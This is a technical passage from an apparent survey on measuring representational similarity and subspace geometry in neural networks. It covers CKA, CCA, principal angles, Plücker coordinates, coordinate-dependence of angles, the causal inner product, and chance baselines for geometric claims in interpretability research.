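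This can even reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain area and two models, one matching its first three components and the other matching the next three. The second model had the higher CCA with the full population, but the first scored higher with a sample of 30 neurons and 200 inputs. They also developed a correction that estimates how far the components have drifted, assuming the variances fall off as a power law. When the two populations were identical, the correction brought the estimate close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. It also raised the scores for recordings from the monkey visual cortex, but the true similarity there is unknown. Interpretability researchers can usually record every neuron, so this sampling bias mainly affects comparisons with brains.

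Noise in the training data can also make networks differ. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between the directions that two such networks learn. Their formula gives these values:

| Training examples per input dimension | Equal signal and noise | Signal five times the noise |
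|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

With one example per dimension, the network has just enough freedom to fit every example, including its noise, so two networks learn unrelated directions. Image classifiers trained on noisy labels were also least alike near the corresponding point, though the effect was smaller. Umar and Laio measured how well nearest neighbours in one network predict those in the other, so their numbers do not apply to CKA.

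They also found that networks that perform better on new data are not always more alike. With plenty of training data, networks trained at different noise levels had about the same error, but those trained on cleaner data had more similar representations. Cleaner or more plentiful data could therefore contribute to the apparent convergence of large models, although the study did not test large models.

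Even without noise, two equally good networks can have different geometries. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode an angle. Their preferred angles are 90° apart, and each neuron responds to angles within 90° of its preferred angle. If the preferred angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, inputs at 0° and 90° each activate a different neuron, so their activations are perpendicular. If we shift all the preferred angles by 45°, each of these inputs activates two neurons, and one neuron responds to both inputs, so the dot product of their activations rises from 0 to 0.5. Both networks encode every angle perfectly, but their CKA on inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° is only 0.82.

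The same thing happened when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The CKA between two autoencoders fell as the offset between their preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91, but the offset had no clear relation to how well an autoencoder reconstructed the images. The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad responses cover the circle. In the simple model, the largest change in similarity is 0.5 with four neurons and 0.025 with sixteen. Training can undo this benefit by making many neurons respond alike or by silencing all but four. The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike, and a task that depends on upright images could favour one of them.

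### Different networks with high scores

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how a network's neurons divide up their work without changing its similarity scores. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra loss that made neurons specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then compared both groups with the ordinary networks:

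| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialized networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure treats each neuron, a column of the activation table, as a point determined by its responses, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of neurons. CCA uses only the span of the columns, so it cannot distinguish columns that form ten tight clusters from columns that are spread out evenly.

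CKA and Procrustes distance cannot detect this difference by design, because both ignore rotations, and rotating activation space can turn specialized neurons into mixed ones. This matters if the difference affects what the networks do. Bertram and colleagues found that the specialized networks used less overlapping sets of neurons for different digits and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% compared with 31.8%). The accuracy difference is small, and the extra loss could have caused it without the arrangement of the neurons playing a part. Even so, CKA did not reveal that the two groups would behave differently on unfamiliar images.

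Networks can also score as highly similar when their activations differ in curved geometry. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) compared networks that learn new features during training with networks that mostly keep their initial ones. Common similarity measures gave the two high scores, but a measure based on distances along the curved surface of activations distinguished them.

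### Shared geometry or shared features

A linear CKA of exactly 1 means the two centred sets of activations match after a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale. On the inputs tested, every direction in one network then has a counterpart in the other with proportional responses, so any feature a linear probe can read from one network can also be read from the other. The networks may still differ on other inputs, and the score does not identify which directions are features.

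A CKA score slightly below 1 guarantees much less than a score of exactly 1. Suppose two networks share ten perpendicular components of equal variance, and each also has a private component with a tenth of the variance of a shared one, or about 1% of the network's total. CKA is 10/(10 + 0.1²), or 0.999, although each network has a feature that the other lacks. CCA is 10/11, or 0.91, because it gives the private component as much weight as any other. A CKA of 0.999 could be badly misleading if the missing feature controls whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

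*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, with suitable normalization, a small Procrustes distance between two networks' representations means that linear decoders for the two networks give similar outputs on average over many tasks. The outputs can still differ greatly on a single task.

A high score that exceeds its chance level is therefore good evidence that two networks share overall geometry, especially along the directions with the most variance, but weak evidence that they share any particular feature. A more direct test would be to find a feature's subspace in one network, map it into the other with the best rotation, and check whether it detects the same property on new inputs. Intervening in that subspace could then show whether the second network also uses the feature.

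## Wedge products and Plücker coordinates

Principal angles and projectors do not depend on the order of a subspace's basis vectors. Exterior algebra accounts for that order by describing the subspace in terms of the area or volume that its basis vectors enclose, with a plus or minus sign for their handedness.

### Signed areas

Two vectors u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂) in a plane form adjacent sides of a parallelogram. The determinant u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ gives its signed area, which is positive if the shorter turn from u to v is anticlockwise and negative if it is clockwise. The wedge product u∧v extends this signed area to spaces of any dimension. *Isospectral Steering* (Sabbagh and Georgiou, 2026), a control theory paper, gives its key property as u∧v = −(v∧u). Swapping the vectors reverses the sign, so u∧u must be zero, just as a parallelogram with u for both adjacent sides has no area.

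In three dimensions the parallelogram can tilt, so one number is no longer enough. The wedge product then has one coordinate for each pair of axes, pᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ, which is the signed area of the parallelogram's shadow on the plane of those two axes. For u = (1, 0, 2) and v = (0, 1, 2), the coordinates are

p₁₂ = 1×1 − 0×0 = 1

p₁₃ = 1×2 − 2×0 = 2

p₂₃ = 0×2 − 2×1 = −2.

These are the Plücker coordinates of the plane that u and v span. The squared areas of the shadows add up to the squared area of the parallelogram, so the parallelogram's area is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The cross product has the same three numbers in reverse order, with the sign of p₁₃ changed. This gives (−2, −2, 1), which is perpendicular to the plane. In four or more dimensions, a plane has many perpendicular directions, so a single perpendicular vector can't specify it, but the wedge product still does.

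Any k vectors in d dimensions can be written as the columns of a d-by-k matrix. Each choice of k rows gives a k-by-k submatrix, and its determinant is one Plücker coordinate. The squares of these coordinates sum to the squared k-dimensional volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the vectors.

### Changing the basis

Suppose another analyst describes the same plane by two different combinations of u and v. Multiplying out gives

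(au + bv)∧(a′u + b′v) = (ab′ − ba′) u∧v,

because u∧u and v∧v vanish and v∧u equals −u∧v. All the coordinates therefore change by the same factor. With u + v and 2v as the new basis, for example, they become (2, 4, −4), exactly twice the old ones. In general, as *Computing Picard Schemes* (2026) explains, the factor is the determinant of the matrix that changes the basis. The ratios between the coordinates identify the subspace, whichever basis we start from.

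The factor between two orthonormal bases is either 1 or −1. Every subspace therefore has exactly two wedges of length 1, which differ only in sign. *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (Mandolesi, 2019) defines an orientation of the subspace as a choice between these two wedges.

Most lists of numbers are not the Plücker coordinates of any subspace. In four dimensions, the six coordinates of a plane always satisfy p₁₂p₃₄ − p₁₃p₂₄ + p₁₄p₂₃ = 0. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) gives the example e₁∧e₂ + e₃∧e₄, which has p₁₂ = p₃₄ = 1 and all other coordinates 0. The left side is then 1, so no plane has these coordinates. For the same reason, the average of several planes' Plücker coordinates usually does not correspond to any plane.

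### The determinant and the principal angles

The inner product of two wedges is the determinant of the matrix of dot products between their vectors. By the Cauchy–Binet theorem, it also equals the dot product of their Plücker coordinates. For subspaces with orthonormal bases U and V, the inner product of the wedges of the basis vectors is det(UᵀV).

The decomposition UᵀV = AΣBᵀ, which gave the principal angles, also gives this determinant. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. A and B are rotations or reflections, so their determinants are 1 or −1, and Σ has the cosines of the principal angles on its diagonal. Hence

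det(UᵀV) = ± cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₖ.

For the two planes in the first section, which are separated by angles of 30° and 60°, the result is 0.866 × 0.5, or 0.43. Mandolesi (2021), in *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces*, interprets its absolute value as the factor by which volumes shrink when we project one subspace onto the other. A square of area 1 in the second plane projects to a region of area 0.43 in the first.

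Because the cosines multiply, a single right angle makes the determinant zero, however close the subspaces are in every other direction. Many small angles together can also shrink the determinant substantially.

| Principal angles | Projector overlap | Size of the determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 45°, 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30°, 60° | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0°, 90° | 0.50 | 0 |
| ten of 25.8° (cosine 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.35 |
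| two of 45°, 23 of 0° | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| one of 90°, 24 of 0° | 0.96 | 0 |

The last two rows list the two sets of angles that fit the overlap Wang and colleagues reported after training a model to repeat itself more. The determinant would differ between these two sets. But it would be 0 both for the set in which 24 of the 25 directions stayed in place and for two completely perpendicular subspaces, so a reader who saw only the determinant could not distinguish those cases.

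*Expanding the Family of Grassmannian Kernels* (2014) points out that reordering a basis can reverse the sign of the determinant without changing the subspace, so the signed value is not a proper similarity score. Squaring it removes the sign and gives the Binet–Cauchy kernel. *Grassmannian diffusion maps based dimension reduction and classification for high-dimensional data* (2020) considers this kernel but uses one based on projectors, which is less sensitive to the number of dimensions.

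If an analyst has good reason to fix the order of both bases, the sign of the determinant shows whether the two orientations agree. Mandolesi notes that this comparison is meaningless when the determinant is zero. Near zero, a little noise can reverse the sign.

### Billions of coordinates

A three-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space has 4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094 / 6 Plücker coordinates, or about 11.4 billion, but only 3 × 4,093 = 12,279 degrees of freedom. At two bytes per number, the Plücker coordinates would take up about 23 gigabytes, while an orthonormal basis would take up about 25 kilobytes. *Computing Picard Schemes* prefers basis matrices because they are smaller and because recovering a subspace from its Plücker coordinates is cumbersome.

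Two three-dimensional subspaces can be compared without listing all their Plücker coordinates, because det(UᵀV) needs only a 3-by-3 table of dot products. The number of coordinates still matters for interpreting the determinant, because it sets the typical size for random subspaces. A random unit wedge favours no direction in the space of wedges, so the argument that gave k/d for projector overlap gives an average squared determinant of one divided by the number of coordinates. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of Llama's activation space therefore have a determinant of about 0.00001 in size.

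### What volumes add to angles

For two subspaces without a chosen orientation, the determinant adds no information beyond the principal angles. Mandolesi cites a theorem that two pairs of subspaces with the same dimensions have the same principal angles exactly when some rotation or reflection of the whole space carries one pair onto the other. Any score that is unchanged by rotations, reflections and changes of basis must therefore be a function of those angles, and the determinant is one such score.

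For three subspaces, even lines, the pairwise angles do not determine the arrangement. Three lines that meet pairwise at 60° may lie in one plane, like the long diagonals of a regular hexagon, or span three dimensions, like the three edges that meet at a corner of a regular tetrahedron.

To distinguish them, choose a unit vector along each line and call the three dot products a, b and c. The determinant of the table of all their dot products, called the Gram determinant, is

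1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²,

and it equals the squared volume of the box with the three vectors as edges.

| Arrangement | Dot products | Product abc | Gram determinant | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plane | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 | −1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Three dimensions | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.71 |

Reversing one vector changes the sign of two dot products, so abc stays the same and depends only on the lines. Chien and Waldron (2013) prove in *A characterisation of projective unitary equivalence of finite frames* that when no two lines are perpendicular, these triple products and the pairwise angles together determine any number of lines up to a rotation or reflection. If some lines are perpendicular, products of more than three dot products around a cycle of lines may be necessary.

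The example bears on feature splitting because three dictionary directions could be fragments of a feature that fills a plane, or they could span three dimensions, and a table of unsigned angles may not show which. Dictionary directions have signs, though, so their signed cosines distinguish the two cases. Projectors do too. If P, Q and R project onto the three lines, tr(PQR) equals abc, which in the example is −1/8 when the lines lie in a plane and 1/8 when they span three dimensions. The unsigned angles leave out a relation among all three lines. The volume gives an intuitive measure of it, but we can also measure it without exterior algebra.

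Pairwise angles also don't fully determine how three or more larger subspaces are arranged. *Geometry of degenerate quantum states, configurations of m-planes and invariants* (2024) shows that, in complex spaces, describing such a configuration requires extra matrices, which record how the principal vectors for one pair line up with those for another. If interpretability researchers compare the subspaces for months, weekdays and hours two at a time, even the full list of angles for every pair may not determine their joint arrangement.

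Pustejovsky (2026), in *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics*, makes a broader, conceptual case for the wedge product. The dot product of two word vectors is a single number, while their wedge product records the plane they span and which vector comes first. Pustejovsky wants to use this order to distinguish the agent of an action from its recipient, and argues that such a representation would be easier to interpret. The size of the wedge follows from the vectors' lengths and dot product, |u∧v|² = |u|²|v|² − (u·v)², so only the plane and its orientation are new. The wedge also loses information, since adding any multiple of u to v leaves u∧v unchanged.

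### A language model built from Plücker coordinates

Zhang (2025), in *Attention Is Not What You Need*, puts Plücker coordinates inside the network. In a transformer, attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens. Zhang argues that these weights are too numerous to summarize and that this is a major reason why large models are hard to interpret. Zhang's model replaces attention with the following steps:

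1. A learned linear map reduces each token's 256-dimensional activation to a vector z with 32 coordinates.
2. The layer pairs each token with others at fixed distances, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 tokens away.
3. For each pair, it computes the 496 Plücker coordinates of the plane that the two vectors span, and scales the list to length 1.
4. A second learned map turns each list into a 256-dimensional vector, and the layer averages these vectors over the distances.
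5. A learned gate decides, coordinate by coordinate, how much of the original activation to keep and how much of the average to mix in.

The rest of the layer is the same as in a transformer. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for attention it grows with the square of the length. However, Zhang's implementation was slower than a transformer at the lengths tested, up to 256 tokens.

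Because of the scaling in the third step, two vectors 5° apart produce the same features as two perpendicular vectors in the same plane with the same handedness. The layer therefore discards how similar two tokens are, which attention relies on.

Zhang also describes pairing each token with later ones and calls this consistent with predicting text from left to right. Taken literally, this pairing would let the model see the token it has to predict. The scores are modest, so the code probably works differently.

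Zhang compared the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with that of transformers of similar size. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict as the next token, so lower is better. Zhang also tested the model on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. alphaXiv (2026) later repeated both tests in *Attention Is Not All You Need*.

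| Test | Plücker model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, 6 layers, perplexity | 275.7 | 248.4 |
| WikiText-2, 12 layers, perplexity | 261.1 | 235.2 |
| SNLI, accuracy | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| alphaXiv: WikiText-2, best model of each kind | 244.6 | 168.7 |
| alphaXiv: SNLI, accuracy | 71.3% | 66.7% |

By these figures, the gap on WikiText-2 is 11% at both depths, although Zhang suggests that it narrows with depth. (The paper's text pairs the six-layer runs with different transformer scores, which would put the six-layer gap between 9% and 14%.) When alphaXiv repeated the experiment, the gap was 45%, mainly because the transformer did much better. It reached 168.7 with the same depth and text length for which Zhang had reported 235.2, so Zhang's baseline was probably undertrained or poorly tuned.

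The SNLI result in Zhang's paper is weak evidence about whether attention can be replaced. Both versions were small classifiers on top of DistilBERT, a pretrained model that uses attention, and they differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The 4.5-point advantage in alphaXiv's test, which trained the classification heads from scratch, is better evidence that Plücker features can be useful for this task.

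Zhang proposes the Plücker coordinates as candidate "explanatory invariants", arguing that they are finite in number, obey known equations and allow comparison between layers. The paper reports no attempt to match a coordinate to a property of the text or to predict the model's behaviour from one, and it lists such studies as future work.

The number of coordinates is a reason to doubt the proposal as it stands. With six distances, a layer computes 2,976 coordinates per token, whereas four attention heads reading 128 tokens give each token at most 512 weights. Each plane has only 60 degrees of freedom, so it has a shorter description than its Plücker coordinates.

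Individual coordinates are not invariants of the model either. Rotating the 32-dimensional space in the first step can change every Plücker coordinate, and a matching change to the map in the fourth step leaves the output unchanged. Two copies of the model could therefore behave identically on every text but have different values for a coordinate that an analyst had labelled. The rotation would not change the angles between the planes, so these angles are better candidates for the invariants Zhang is looking for.

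## Do the angles belong to the network or to the chosen coordinates?

Rotating a layer's coordinates changes the Plücker coordinates of its subspaces but not the principal angles between them. Other changes of coordinates also alter the angles, and in some parts of a network the next layer can undo these changes exactly. An angle measured there may reflect the analyst's choice of coordinates more than the network.

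### The same function with different angles

Suppose a two-neuron layer represents a word's gender along (1, 0) and its language along (0, 1). A word with gender 2 and language 3 then has the activation (2, 3), and the next layer reads the two values with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we replace every activation (a, b) with (a + b, b), the gender direction is still (1, 0), but the language direction becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them falls from 90° to 45°. If the next layer now reads gender with the weights (1, −1) and language with the same weights as before, it still gets 2 and 3 from the new activation (5, 3), and the network's output is the same for every input. The next layer can undo any invertible matrix in this way, as in the argument for CCA.

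Such a change can give two planes almost any principal angles. In four dimensions, an invertible matrix can turn any two planes that share only the origin into any other two such planes. The planes at 30° and 60° from the first section could become perpendicular, or lie 1° apart. Yao and colleagues sort common measures by the changes they survive:

| Property | Any invertible linear map | Rotation, reflection or overall scaling |
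|---|---|---|
| Dimension of a subspace | Same | Same |
| Whether one subspace contains another | Same | Same |
| Dimension of the intersection | Same | Same |
| Principal angles and distances based on them | Can change | Same |
| Span of the leading principal components | Can change | Same |
| Effective rank | Can change | Same |

Probes and steering vectors also change differently. In the example, the vector that adds gender is still (1, 0), but the probe that reads it is now (1, −1). The cosine between them has fallen from 1 to 0.71, although both work as well as before.

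Some interventions depend on the coordinates too. Researchers often erase a feature by removing the activation's component along the feature's direction. In the original coordinates, this turns (2, 3) into (0, 3), and the next layer reads a gender of 0. In the new coordinates, it turns (5, 3) into (0, 3), and the next layer reads a gender of −3.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured how large these effects can be. Cain multiplied the hidden activations of a small digit classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. Each input's ten nearest neighbours had a Jaccard overlap of 0.72 with the original ten, meaning that 72% of all the neighbours in the two lists combined, counting each once, were in both.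 Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the 28% Cain reports. In an image classifier, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of inputs.

The unchanged predictions follow from the algebra, and the size of the distortion depends on the matrix Cain chose. The experiments don't show that training would ever produce such distorted coordinates. Cain leaves open how far the result applies to transformers, whose other components may restrict the choice of coordinates.

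### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth, in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, goes further and allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at every layer, including curved ones. Near a given activation, a layer behaves approximately like a matrix. Changing the coordinates before and after the layer multiplies this matrix on each side by an invertible matrix, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank. Rank is therefore the only local property that these changes always preserve. If a layer maps 512 dimensions to 512 dimensions but its output depends on only 22 numbers, that bottleneck of 22 dimensions is present in every coordinate system.

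Changing coordinates also preserves topology. If the inputs that produce a certain output form a closed loop, they do so in all coordinates. A continuous circle of times of the week would therefore still be a loop, but it could be any shape and need not lie in a plane. Flatness isn't preserved, because a curved change of coordinates can bend a flat subspace.

Sparsity also stops counting as evidence, since any layer's function is sparse in some coordinates. Wentworth thinks sparsity should matter in a working theory of interpretability, and guesses that low-dimensional bottlenecks would explain a bit less than half of what researchers want to know. The argument therefore gives researchers a reason to look for preferred coordinates. Wentworth suggests these might come from the data, the training process or the distribution of initial weights, and favours coordinates that change little when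 the weights change slightly.

### What the architecture fixes

The transformer architecture rules out most of these changes in the residual stream, where researchers usually measure angles. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. All layers share this stream, so they must also share its coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that the same rotation has to apply to every matrix that writes to the stream, and every matrix that reads from it has to undo that rotation.

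Normalization restricts the choice of coordinates even more. Most current language models divide the activation by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads the stream, a step called RMSNorm. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same length, but the earlier change of coordinates turns them into (2, 0) and (2, 2), with lengths of 2 and 2.83. Normalization would then shrink the second more than the first. Fixed weights cannot correct for this, because the correction depends on the input. Only rotations, reflections and overall scaling change all lengths by the same factor, and these preserve angles.

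RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains stay separate from the other weights and differ between coordinates, the only rotations and reflections allowed are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Folding the gains into the next layer's weights allows all rotations again. Principal angles in the residual stream are the same either way.

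This protection doesn't extend to the inside of an attention head. A head compares tokens through the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every such product unchanged but can alter the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order, reduce this freedom but don't remove it. The change doesn't affect the subspaces that Yamagiwa and colleagues compared, because they lie in the residual stream and only their basis changes.

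In Llama-style models, the neurons between attention layers can similarly be rescaled without changing the network's output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that one can multiply a neuron's activity by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant. Using a different constant for each neuron changes the angles between subspaces of neuron activity.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

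The final step of a language model doesn't determine the angles either. The model gives each word in its vocabulary an output vector γ, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ), where λ is the final activation. Multiplying the output vectors by an invertible matrix and the activations by the transpose of its inverse leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it doesn't single out an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

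Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose one by adding a requirement about meaning. Concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", should be perpendicular. An inner product with this property is called causal. To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept says little about the value of the other. This leads to the formula

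⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. It is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

In the slanted coordinates from the first example, the formula makes gender and language perpendicular again. Suppose each concept is −1 or 1 in the four words, and the words' output vectors after the change of coordinates are (−2, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Then C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). With u = (1, 0) for gender and v = (1, 1) for language, C⁻¹v is (0, 1), so ⟨u, v⟩ = 0. Any other invertible change of coordinates would give the same result, because C changes along with the vectors. One can also compute principal angles this way, by whitening both subspaces first.

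The requirement doesn't determine a unique inner product, because it leaves as many free numbers as the space has dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for setting them. With the formula above, most unrelated pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2 7B. The ordinary dot product also did surprisingly well there, but in Gemma 2B only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings.

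They also used the inner product to turn differences between output vectors into steering vectors. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In a broader test, it raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king". These results are better evidence than the right angles, because they test what the model does. But they cover only the last layer and concepts that a single output word can express.

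### Are the standard coordinates special?

Researchers have less reason to worry about other coordinates if the network's own coordinates carry meaning, and training gives some reason to expect that they do. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside the attention heads, so they computed the same function at the start. Plain gradient descent treats such copies alike. Under Adam, a widely used method that scales each coordinate's update separately, the copies diverged at the first step, and their combined query–key matrices differed by 56% at the end of training.

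Training can favor certain coordinates without making them meaningful. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that the Adam optimizer causes the unusually large activations in a few coordinates of many transformers. When researchers trained in a rotated basis, these outliers disappeared and performance did not get worse.

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes a stronger case for the standard coordinates, using only their signs. Nalagatla ran each token in a model's vocabulary through the model without surrounding text. For a category such as animals, the method takes 50 example words and selects the coordinates whose signs best separate those words from the rest of the vocabulary. It scores any token by the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign. Averaged across 175 categories, a random category member outscored a random non-member 97.5–99.3% of the time in four language models.

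The signs also affected the output. Nalagatla flipped the selected signs near the end of the model without changing the coordinates' sizes. In Qwen 3.5-4B, this lowered the scores of animal words by 11.6 on average, while flipping the signs of the same number of random coordinates lowered them by 2.2.

Nalagatla's controls include random signs, random sets of words and untrained models, but not a random rotation of the activations before reading the signs. The method should still work after such a rotation. A random axis gives two vectors separated by an angle θ the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180°. Vectors 60° apart therefore agree on about 67% of signs, while unrelated ones agree on 50%, give or take about one percentage point with 2,560 coordinates. This means that signs along almost any set of axes would detect a category whose members point in similar directions. Flipping the right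 signs would also weaken that shared direction in any basis.

The results are good evidence that signs preserve much of the information in an activation. They do not show that the standard coordinates are better than others, and Nalagatla does not claim that these coordinates are unique or optimal.

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure called Shesha that does depend on the coordinates. It works as follows:

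1. Divide the coordinates at random into two halves.
2. In each half, calculate the cosine distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, and average it over many random divisions.

A high score means that much the same inputs look similar in either half of the coordinates. When Raju rotated one set of activations onto its principal axes, the score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at exactly 1. The score is useful for judging whether an analysis of selected neurons would give similar results with other neurons.

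However, a high score doesn't show that individual coordinates are meaningful. A random rotation spreads each direction over many coordinates, so either half of them should then preserve most of the geometry. A low score may be more interesting. DINOv2 scored in the bottom quarter of 170 image models on five of six datasets, despite performing well on new tasks. Comparing its score with that of a randomly rotated copy would show whether its coordinates are unusual.

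### Right angles by chance

Even with a fixed inner product, a right angle may mean very little. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) applies the causal inner product to categories, using vectors estimated for over 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. It reports that related categories, such as kinds of animal, form polytopes, flat-sided shapes with one category at each corner. It also reports that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is perpendicular to the vector for the broad concept.

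Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on concepts that should not have this geometry. They made five nonsense categories, each with around 100 unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and polytopes. The directions for joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one might expect them to be opposite. Real categories formed polytopes even when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

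Whitening explains part of this. If a vocabulary has no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular, whatever the words mean. Let a, b and c be the perpendicular unit vectors of any three words, and let their average m = (a + b + c)/3 represent an invented category. The step from the category to its first member is a − m. Its dot product with m is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the step is perpendicular to m, just as the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

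Real models have far more words in their vocabularies than dimensions in their vectors, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are still nearly perpendicular. To see why, take two random vectors of length 1 and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates are equally likely to be large, so each square averages 1/n. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. In Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions it is 0.022, which is about 1.3° from a right angle.

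Polytopes are just as easy to get by chance. Five random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form the corners of a four-dimensional shape, and a sixth random point will almost never lie inside it, because the shape has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

This criticism doesn't affect all the evidence for the causal inner product. For 26 of the 27 concepts, Park, Choe and Veitch found that a concept's word pairs aligned with the direction estimated from its other pairs much better than random pairs did. There is no reason to expect nonsense categories to pass that test. The steering results don't depend on right angles being surprising either.

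Some of the large cosines reported need a better baseline, though. Concepts involving verb forms were clearly similar to each other, but their word pairs also shared words. The differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" have a cosine of 0.5 even if all three word vectors are perpendicular to one another and of equal length. A fair comparison would use invented concepts whose word pairs share words in the same way.

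### Large overlaps by chance

As with the arithmetic tasks, random directions can set too low a baseline, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that even the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders are unevenly spread, especially in the middle layers. A few dominant directions can make unrelated activations look similar. If one direction accounts for half the variance of Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions, the absolute cosine between two unrelated activations is typically about 0.34, compared with 0.016 if the variance is equal in all directions.

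The effect on subspaces can be even greater. Two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 4/4,096, or about 0.001. If both contain the same dominant direction, their smallest principal angle is 0° and their overlap is at least 0.25. That direction might reflect only that both sets of prompts are in English or have a similar format.

The best baseline therefore depends on the claim:

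| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Two concepts share a subspace | Subspaces fitted in the same way to unrelated concepts, using similar prompts |
| Concepts are perpendicular or form a polytope | Nonsense concepts with the same number of words and the same whitening |
| Training created the geometry | The same analysis of an untrained network |
| The standard coordinates are special | The same analysis after a random rotation |

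Random subspaces of the whole activation space are still useful for catching errors and comparing dimensions, but beating them is only a first step. Removing the dominant directions or whitening the activations can also help, although whitening is as sensitive to noise as CCA.

### Which subspace claims stand

Claims about dimension and containment, such as the claim that days of the week need a plane, hold up best against the coordinate objection. An invertible linear map can turn the circle of days into an ellipse, but it can't fit the circle onto a line or change the order of the days. The general test for irreducible features is less secure, because Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts when looking for independent parts. Two independent quantities that fill a square will fill a parallelogram in slanted coordinates. No rotation makes the parallelogram's coordinates independent,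 so the test would wrongly treat the pair as one irreducible feature. Allowing all invertible linear maps would fix this.

Angles measured in the residual stream, as in the studies of arithmetic tasks and personas, also withstand the coordinate objection, at least as facts about one trained network. To claim that an angle reflects how such models generally work, researchers would also have to find it in networks trained from different random starting points, as Yao and colleagues point out. Angles between keys or between subspaces of neuron activity are weaker evidence, because they depend on a choice of scale or inner product that the network's function doesn't fix.

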